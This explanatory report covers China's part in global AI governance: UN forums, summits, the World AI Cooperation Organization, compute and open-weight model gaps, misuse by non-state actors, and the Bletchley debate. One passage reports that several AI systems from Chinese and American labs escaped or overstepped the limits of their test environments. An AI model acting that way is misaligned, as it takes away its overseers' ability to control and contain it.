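# China's place in global AI governance and the shared interest in keeping AI from malicious non-state actors

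## Who makes the rules for AI, and where China stands

Global AI governance consists of the rules, standards, institutions and regular talks through which states try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. No single body is in charge of it. Unlike nuclear energy, which has an international agency with inspectors, AI has scattered forums, many of them only a few years old, and few can make binding rules. The two diplomats who chaired the first UN-wide meeting on the subject, in July 2026, observed in their summary that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

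Binding rules, where they exist, come from national governments and the European Union, and they differ widely. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington, describes two of the approaches. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed the Act's obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Companies therefore make many of the choices about safeguards and release, since private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International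 Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

States also govern AI together, and a government can take part by attending a meeting, signing the resulting text, exchanging technical information, sharing in decisions, or accepting an obligation that others can hold it to. It matters which of these forms of participation a country is granted or refused, and most existing forums offer only the weaker ones.

### Forums open to every state

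The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the two main universal forums, both of which belong to the United Nations and are limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. The assessment must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can inform governments but not tell them which policy to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups discuss cooperation. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs and makes no rules.

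China is in both. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Chinese experts, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. No country may have more than two members.

The United States has been reluctant to support the panel. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but when it appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, quotes the American delegate calling the panel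 and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Chinese delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to develop and use AI) as a core issue.

Most governments seem to share that priority. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other participants ranked safety first. One reason is that, by a UN trade agency's count cited by the United Nations panel, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, have no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

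That first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 sent delegations. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser as its speaker. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has yet to decide whether the Dialogue will continue after that.

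### Forums by invitation

Other forums are open only to invited participants. The best known are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and have since been held in Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026), among other places. The host government decides whom to invite, and Britain's decision to invite China to the first summit drew objections. The summits produce non-binding declarations.

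The most durable product of the AI summits is probably a scientific report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the nations at Bletchley mandated the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. China backs the 2026 edition, but the United States, which backed the first, declined to back this one.

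The G7 is far more exclusive. Its members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The EU also takes part. The group can issue joint declarations and encourage its members to align their laws. China is not a member, and it was not among the partner countries that France invited to the June 2026 summit at Évian. Tanner and colleagues list those countries as India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies were invited, and they had a working lunch with the leaders. The G7 also has a reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. Officials updated it in May, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

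Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and these have formed an international network. The network does technical work on how to run tests and compare results between countries. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with the companies. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

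The two leading powers have also begun to form their own groups of countries. The United States runs Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and 29 countries, none of them Western, signed its founding agreement in July. Several of the experts whom Brookings convened that month worried that the two groups would push everyone further toward seeing AI governance as a contest between two camps.

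### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first official bilateral meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. In May 2026, in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by scholars linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, recounts this history. The scholars' centre and Brookings have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. In such talks, which diplomats call Track II, experts and former officials meet but cannot commit their governments.

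Official talks can commit the two governments to whatever both accept, including practical details that 163 delegations would struggle to agree on. But they exclude everyone else. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, is careful to deny that such cooperation would amount to a "G2".

### What China builds

China's weight in these discussions comes mostly from its AI industry. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. "Notable" is a broad category, and the American lead is larger among frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that merges the results of many tests into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average,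 with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2026 the three companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still all American.

The pattern is similar for computing power, though the figures are less certain. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%, according to the UN panel, whose figures match an Epoch AI count dated May 2025. A newer estimate, from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is based on customs records and domestic production instead. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That would leave about 18% for all other countries, so on this measure China has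 a significant share, but a smaller one than those countries combined.

The gap between the biggest data centres is even wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's total computing power is uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. An error of that size would noticeably change China's share of global computing power, but not the ranking of countries.

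China leads in one category, open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models, the numbers that determine how they behave, without the developer's control. In the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159. American companies publish open-weight models too, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 141.

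The best freely available models are only slightly behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, and it is the more relevant figure for anyone worried about criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a comparison from October 2026 in which the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

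The worry is about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from a malfunction. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and other people can remove the safeguards by training the model further. The United Nations panel rates the ability of open-weight developers to mitigate misuse as "almost none". Developers of closed models have the most control available, but the panel still calls it insufficient.

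A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist network, a criminal gang or someone acting alone. The panel warns that advanced AI may let even novice private actors do damage in areas from fraud and cybersecurity to biotechnology. If the lag stays the same, an ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards in spring could be available in a free download by the end of the year, quite possibly from China.

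### Two questions that people run together

China's participation in global AI governance could range from attending a meeting to accepting an obligation. In an essay for Xiao and colleagues, Sun argues that China should take part, because no framework for governing technology can work without China and the United States. Sun also argues that the misuse of AI by non-state actors is a shared threat that gives China and other countries a reason to cooperate, because no country acting alone can deal with AI that helps terrorist organisations.

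Whether China should help make the rules for AI is a separate question from whether the threat of malicious non-state actors is a reason to cooperate with it. A government might accept on principle that China has an equal right to a seat at the UN and still expect no help from it against terrorists. Another might want China kept out of its summits but still want a direct line to Beijing in case a criminal group gets hold of something dangerous. The questions also call for different evidence. The first depends on who is entitled to make the rules and whether China would keep them. The second depends on how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and how well one country's safeguards can protect it when the other's fail.

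## China's claim that every country should take part

Since 2023, the Chinese government has maintained much the same position, that all states are entitled to make the rules for AI on equal terms. It has set out this position in five main texts, whose demands differ. The most ambitious demand, an equal share in decisions, became explicit only in 2025.

### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2026 speech

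Xi Jinping announced the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang notes in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* that this was two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the Initiative, China asserted that every country has the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". The mention of social systems would rule out treating a one-party state differently for being one. China also asked for more say for developing countries and backed UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. Much of the rest, such as testing systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control, resembles what Britain, the United States and the EU were proposing at the time. For Huang, the new element was national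 sovereignty as a separate principle. In a November 2022 position paper, China had asked only for regulation suited to "national conditions".

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published in full as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more practical than the Initiative. Most of its thirteen points concern data centres, electricity, data sets, technical standards and training. It names the United Nations as the "main channel" and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up a month later. It adds proposals, including sharing threat information and creating platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. It omits the Initiative's claim of equal rights and its attack on exclusive groups.

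China's deputy foreign minister returned to both themes that September at the UN launch of the Dialogue. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) listed five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. Sovereign equality means that all states have equal standing, whatever their size, wealth or political system. Ma concluded from this that every state has a right to contribute to decisions.

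The two most recent texts come from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his opening speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for openness, security, respect for different civilisations and stronger global governance. He also offered developing countries a total of 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. China will also set up AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

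Xi also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk in connection with AI.

The conference also produced a fifteen-point text, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The statement is worded as a record of what the conference "noted" and "stressed", but it was already out on the opening day, 17 July, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). China's assistant foreign minister attended the High-Level Meeting on governance the next day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). The statement is therefore good evidence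 of what the host wanted but weak evidence of what more than a hundred delegations thought.

### Four claims in one passage

Ma put the position most compactly in remarks on sovereign equality. Ma said that all countries have a right to AI development and are entitled to take part in governance, to "contribute to the decision making", and to benefit from the results "on an equal footing".

These demands require different things of other countries. A right to develop AI mostly requires them not to interfere, though China would add that they should stop withholding chips. Taking part in governance requires a seat and a chance to speak. If a country also has a share in decisions, other governments must at least count its vote before adopting a rule. A share in the benefits requires someone to provide training, technology or money.

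A country can have one of these without the others. The delegations at the Geneva Dialogue took part in governance but decided nothing. A country whose hospitals run on a free Chinese model gets some of the benefit but has no say in how the developer builds it.

An equal right to develop AI also does not imply an equal share in decisions about it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's right to develop nuclear power for peaceful purposes, yet a board of 35 countries takes most of the decisions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Deriving a vote on a technology's rules from the right to develop it requires a further premise, for instance that anyone who has to live under a rule should have a say in making it. Many people would accept that premise, but it needs its own defence. Even if it is accepted, it is not obvious that China should have a vote on an American rule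 about what American companies may release, which does not bind China but affects it a great deal.

States can be equally sovereign and have very unequal powers, so sovereign equality does not settle the matter either. The UN Charter proclaims sovereign equality but gives five countries a veto in the Security Council. In the same speech, Ma described China as a permanent member of that council.

China has been more specific about how decisions should be made. In the 2023 Initiative it called for "consensus-based decision-making", under which a proposal fails if any participant objects. This protects small states from large ones, but it also lets any state, including China, block rules it dislikes, so an organisation that works this way may produce few rules.

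### The commitments that come with the claim

China's preference for the United Nations follows fairly directly from the rest of its position. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority, an advantage they lack in the G7 and the OECD. China also does well there, as the vote of 117 to 2 on the scientific panel showed. Its wording has varied a little, though not enough to support firm conclusions. Ma called the UN the "main channel" in 2025 and the chair's statement gives it a "central role", but Xi spoke only of its "important role", a day after China had collected signatures for a new organisation outside the UN.

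Non-interference has two parts in the Initiative. China asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and to obey local law. It also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in another country's "social systems and social order".

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, complained to the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Huang takes this as a reference to American semiconductor controls. The Initiative repeats the complaint without singling out any country, and also objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In 2025 and 2026, Ma and Xi instead criticised the "overstretching" of national security.

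The commitment to give developing countries more voice has the widest appeal, since so many of them have no part in the major discussions. China calls itself a developing country, but Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks its economic weight makes that claim increasingly hard to maintain.

In 2023 China also called on countries to fight together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", a commitment unrelated to equality. In the chair's statement of 2026, the chair named almost the same groups and called for "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale". The chair also asked the world's leading AI companies to build guardrails into their models because of the threat to banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport.

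These passages connect China's position to the argument that all governments are exposed to the same attackers, but they give little detail. Neither text defines "extremist", a word that governments apply to very different people, or explains who would warn whom about what. Ma's five principles do not mention terrorists.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an institution, WAICO, around these ideas. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference of July 2025, and its first members signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the 29 original signatories and eight that signed soon afterwards. SESEC places 16 of the 37 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean,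 and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa have all signed. India and Thailand are not on the list, although Thailand's prime minister attended the conference. Signatories have not had to choose between China and the G7, since Brazil and Kenya were also among France's guests at the G7 summit in June.

In late July, Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, most of them in the Global South. The article does not name them, but they are almost certainly WAICO's original signatories, which also numbered 28 excluding China. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, or 37 partners excluding China.

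Countries that have signed the WAICO agreement are not yet strictly members. The agreement takes effect only after three countries have ratified it, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China became the first to ratify it in early November. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). So far, WAICO has only collected signatures. The training places and regional centres that Xi announced are offers from the Chinese government, not WAICO.

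On paper, WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and two organs, a Council where members make decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, helping members build skills, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its application.

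The voting rules show how far the agreement itself lives up to sovereign equality. The Council can meet once two-thirds of the members are present. It tries for consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of those 20 could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18.

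China could therefore lose a vote in its own organisation. Magliveras worries more about the early days, when there might be only three members. Two would then be enough for a meeting, and both would have to agree, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. Magliveras mistakenly thinks one vote could decide, but he is right that such a body would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

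Formal equality among members may matter less than who funds the organisation and where it is based. Members will pay yearly contributions on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals, if the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Those rules would let a rich host, or its companies, pay for much of the work.

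It is unclear how far WAICO will make rules. Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would then find its work hard to ignore. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, describes WAICO more modestly as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining it will not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development or affect its dealings with others. A Chinese research institute has larger ambitions for WAICO, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The institute expects it to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models, run a fund for training and computing power, and organise the response to AI attacks that cross borders. Magliveras's summary of the agreement includes neither a fund nor a response to attacks.

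China's position is somewhat awkward because its chair's statement urged countries to pay attention to the fragmentation of global AI governance at a conference where it was launching another organisation. China replies that the two efforts support each other, and the UN has not objected. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

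### Why China makes the claim

A government can hold a sound principle for selfish reasons, so whether others should accept China's claim does not depend on its motives. But those motives help to predict what China will do when following the principle would go against its interests.

Chinese scholars mostly accept the claim as stated. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN by a vice dean at Tsinghua University, describes a steady move from the principles of 2023 to the practical cooperation of 2025 and 2026. Xiao argues that the AI divide increasingly separates countries that can shape the technology from those that cannot, and that for many poorer countries, better hospitals and harvests are more urgent than debates about frontier models. The priorities that governments named before the Geneva Dialogue support the second point.

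Jun Wu of Fudan University in Shanghai argues in *From innovation to deployment* (2025) that the Action Plan could speed up digital inclusion in the global South. But Wu also finds its promises of inclusion "state-centric" and short on mechanisms, and sees nothing concrete on how the leading countries would transfer technology fairly.

If China sincerely wants equal inclusion, it should accept equality where it has something to lose. There is a little evidence that it does. It voted for the UN's scientific panel, which limits every country, including China, to two experts, and it can be outvoted under the WAICO agreement. But Taiwan is building its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and data, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, whatever it promises about respecting other cultures.

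Critics often see the position as a reply to American export controls, and the timing fits. The United States banned sales of high-end Nvidia chips to China from October 2022, and a month later China's position paper condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded in 2024 that Beijing was trying to delegitimise the controls while presenting itself as a partner for developing countries. Some Chinese commentators are almost as open about the link to export controls. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, lists access to technology and looser export controls among the issues that China "truly cares about", and also says China wants a fairer voice in making the rules.

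*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), an article on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, makes the same point more harshly. It calls Xi's complaint about overstretched national security "rather brazen", given how China has used its own control of rare earths. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants foreign models, chips and talent because it needs them "at this stage". If Gao is right, Beijing should become less enthusiastic about openness as it needs them less. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its own open models, which would be an early sign of this change.

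Chip controls explain the most pointed language in these texts, but not the training courses and weather warnings, which will not help China get chips. The Action Plan, the longest of the texts before 2026, raises this grievance only in a call to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers".

China's wish for influence in the global South explains those parts better. Basu (2026) describes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* how Beijing's diplomacy has shifted from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that as China's regulatory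 approach spreads, its companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs.

It is unclear how much influence China has gained. In 2024 the Lowy Institute found that China was playing a larger part in international standards bodies, but saw only limited evidence that it had shaped their standards to suit its own interests. The Strategist notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008, revised it in 2014 and won little support. WAICO has had a better start. Schaefer considers its offer more attractive than those of earlier Chinese-led bodies, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before calling it a success. China can also seek influence and still include others, since an engineer from Zambia who gets a training place has it whatever the motive for offering it.

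The harshest interpretation is that China invokes sovereignty to protect state control of information. The Strategist warns that the norms China hopes to export will ignore human and political rights. The texts offer some support for this interpretation. A rule that AI suppliers must obey local law requires foreign companies in China to follow Chinese censorship, and an objection to AI that disturbs a country's "social order" could cover political criticism. Huang thinks such phrases reflect the fear of losing control that Chinese officials voiced after the release of ChatGPT. However, the rule on local law would also require Chinese companies in Europe to obey European privacy law.

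China's conduct does not match its words here. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which Huang notes would have banned China's own practices. The Lowy Institute reports that the Chinese government used AI to spread disinformation during Taiwan's January 2024 election. Beijing would answer that this did not violate its principle because Taiwan is not another country.

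The growing attention to danger does not fit neatly with any of these motives. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. Lu says this is because the risks look less distant now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, and because a country that hopes to lead has to address what worries everyone else. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders and Western safety researchers mean the same thing by "control", since in Chinese policy the word can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology.

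## The case for and against including China

Other governments can decide what to offer China without first settling why it wants to take part. A host gives up very little by letting a Chinese minister attend a meeting. Inviting China to sign the resulting text gives it more, because a government that can refuse to sign has some influence over the wording. Exchanging technical information, such as how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, gives each side knowledge it might misuse. A share in decisions lets China block or outvote other members, and a binding obligation lets those members hold China to its commitments.

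A country can have any of these without the rest. For example, a Chinese company that sells an AI service in Europe has to follow European rules that China had no part in writing, while China has a full say in many nonbinding UN resolutions.

People often defend one level of Chinese participation with a reason that supports only a different level. In September 2023 James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, explained why China was welcome at the coming AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to HuffPost UK, he said Britain could not keep its public safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations" in AI. That is a reason to want Chinese developers to follow safety rules, and a Chinese minister's visit helps only if it eventually leads them to do so.

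Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the artificial intelligence summit. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, she wrote, as quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. That may be a good reason not to rely on China's promises, but it is a weak reason to exclude a Chinese official from a meeting where nobody was going to promise much.

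### What inclusion might achieve

Cleverly argued that rules for dangerous models have to cover the companies that build them. Some of those companies are Chinese, and foreign governments have little power over what a company does in Beijing, so an agreement without China doesn't cover Chinese models.

The premise about who builds the models is well supported, and Chinese models fail in much the same ways as American ones. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, September 2026) lists AI systems that had recently escaped or overstepped the limits of their test environments, including Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

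It is less clear that including China would bring those models under any rules. China's attendance at a summit puts no obligation on Moonshot. China can also regulate its own companies without an international agreement. It published rules for chatbots in July 2023, as the consultant Connor Horsfall points out in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, written just after the Bletchley summit.

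Horsfall also thinks that without global consensus, attempts to reduce the extreme risks of AI will be "futile". That is too strong. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a safeguard that covered only American models would still give banks and hospitals about that long to prepare for a new kind of attack. After that, the safeguard would help much less, particularly if the Chinese model that caught up was free to download.

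The argument from legitimacy is that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. This is a prediction, and a government can accept it while rejecting China's claim to an equal right to write the rules. At a workshop of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, some participants warned that Bletchley might be the only chance to involve China, and that China would take a framework more seriously if it helped shape it. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a London investment firm, reported these warnings in a 2023 essay arguing against the invitation.

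The essay's main evidence against the prediction comes from trade. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 on terms it had negotiated, and according to Air Street Press it still clearly violates many of its promises to open its markets. But existing members demanded those promises under rules that China had mostly not written, so the case may just as well show what happens when a country has to accept other countries' rules to join.

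If the prediction is right, legitimacy requires giving China a share in decisions, because a delegate who only listens has not helped to write the rules. A share in decisions is also what Western governments least want to give.

Each side may also learn things through contact that it could not learn otherwise. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told a San Francisco audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument does not depend on trust or a treaty, and it holds even if China is only allowed to attend.

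It is unclear, though, how much Chinese officials would reveal in talks. Chinese companies already publish model weights, so foreign engineers can study much of the technology without a meeting. The weights don't show what Chinese officials fear or what they would do if a model got out of control, and talks could help answer those questions. But Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read that remark, and they will probably speak less freely to people who openly state such a purpose.

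### What could go wrong

Air Street Press gives Truss's objection more support than her own letter did. Besides trade, it cites a pattern that Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, call "disaster amnesia", in which the Chinese authorities hide bad news about accidents and rarely learn from them. The authorities covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months, and in the 1990s they suppressed reports of HIV-contaminated blood for years. This record matters most for warnings, because a promise to report dangerous AI incidents is worth little from a government that tends to hide disasters.

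Horsfall concedes that Truss may well be right about China's promises but thinks Britain should have invited China anyway. A more useful reply is to limit obligations to what others can check. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without trusting each other, because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Where nobody can check compliance, Truss's objection is a good one against any agreement that depends on Chinese good faith, but not against holding meetings.

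A different worry is that China would change the rules to suit itself and then follow them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Air Street Press, says the overriding goal of China's regulation of algorithms is to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, particularly information control. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values".

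Air Street Press argues that China has pursued the same aim at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which only governments can negotiate. China has tried to move internet standard-setting there from bodies that also include companies and engineers. It has also used Huawei to promote a new internet protocol that would let network operators read what people send, identify the senders and block delivery. According to the essay, China has made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they voted.

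Yet many of these efforts failed because, as the essay explains, democracies rallied to block them. China did not get its candidate, a former Huawei executive, into the ITU's top job in 2022. The democracies could vote against China because they belonged to the same organisation. Keeping China out of a forum protects that forum's rules, but China can write other rules elsewhere, as it is now doing through WAICO, where no Western government is present to object.

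Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May 2026 that an AI dialogue with China would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Opinion did not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to the talks, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

The risk depends on what people exchange. A speech in a plenary session gives away no sensitive information, but detailed test methods might, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is partly a guide to getting that help. Access to an unreleased model would give away much more. Semafor notes that Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed both governments. But the copying that American companies complain of doesn't depend on diplomatic meetings, since the copiers can query a model like any other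 customer.

A larger group may also agree on less. In 2023 Air Street Press argued that democracies had not decided what they wanted to govern (catastrophic risk, fairness or access to the technology) and should settle that among themselves first. China's preference for consensus makes agreement harder. One solution, which Britain tried over two days, is to have a broad group for what everybody accepts and a narrow one for what only allies accept. But China might later be asked to follow the narrow group's rules without having helped write them.

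### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments. It later invited China despite objections from the EU, the United States and Japan, according to Air Street Press. Accusations of Chinese espionage in Parliament had already alarmed many Conservatives. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, wanted to exclude China because it was not part of the "free world". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) observes that the invitation was also in tension with Britain's own strategy, which called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge".

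Sunak defended the decision a week before the summit in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Jeremy Hunt, the finance minister, offered the critics a compromise, saying in Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit* that China would take part in only some of the sessions. The Chinese seem to have had doubts as well. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports two weeks before the summit, and Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

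In the end, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the summit's opening session on 1 November. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that his delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative and repeated its calls for equality and a bigger role for developing countries. The delegation also asked for an international mechanism with universal participation. Horsfall quotes Wu asking countries to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms".

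China and the United States were among the 28 countries that, along with the EU, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each would make its own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". The text contains little, if anything, that a government could clearly violate.

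On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting of governments and company leaders that produced a more specific agreement. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies, but not China, as agreeing to work together on testing new models for risks to national security and public safety. The governments planned to develop common test methods and to share results where it was safe.

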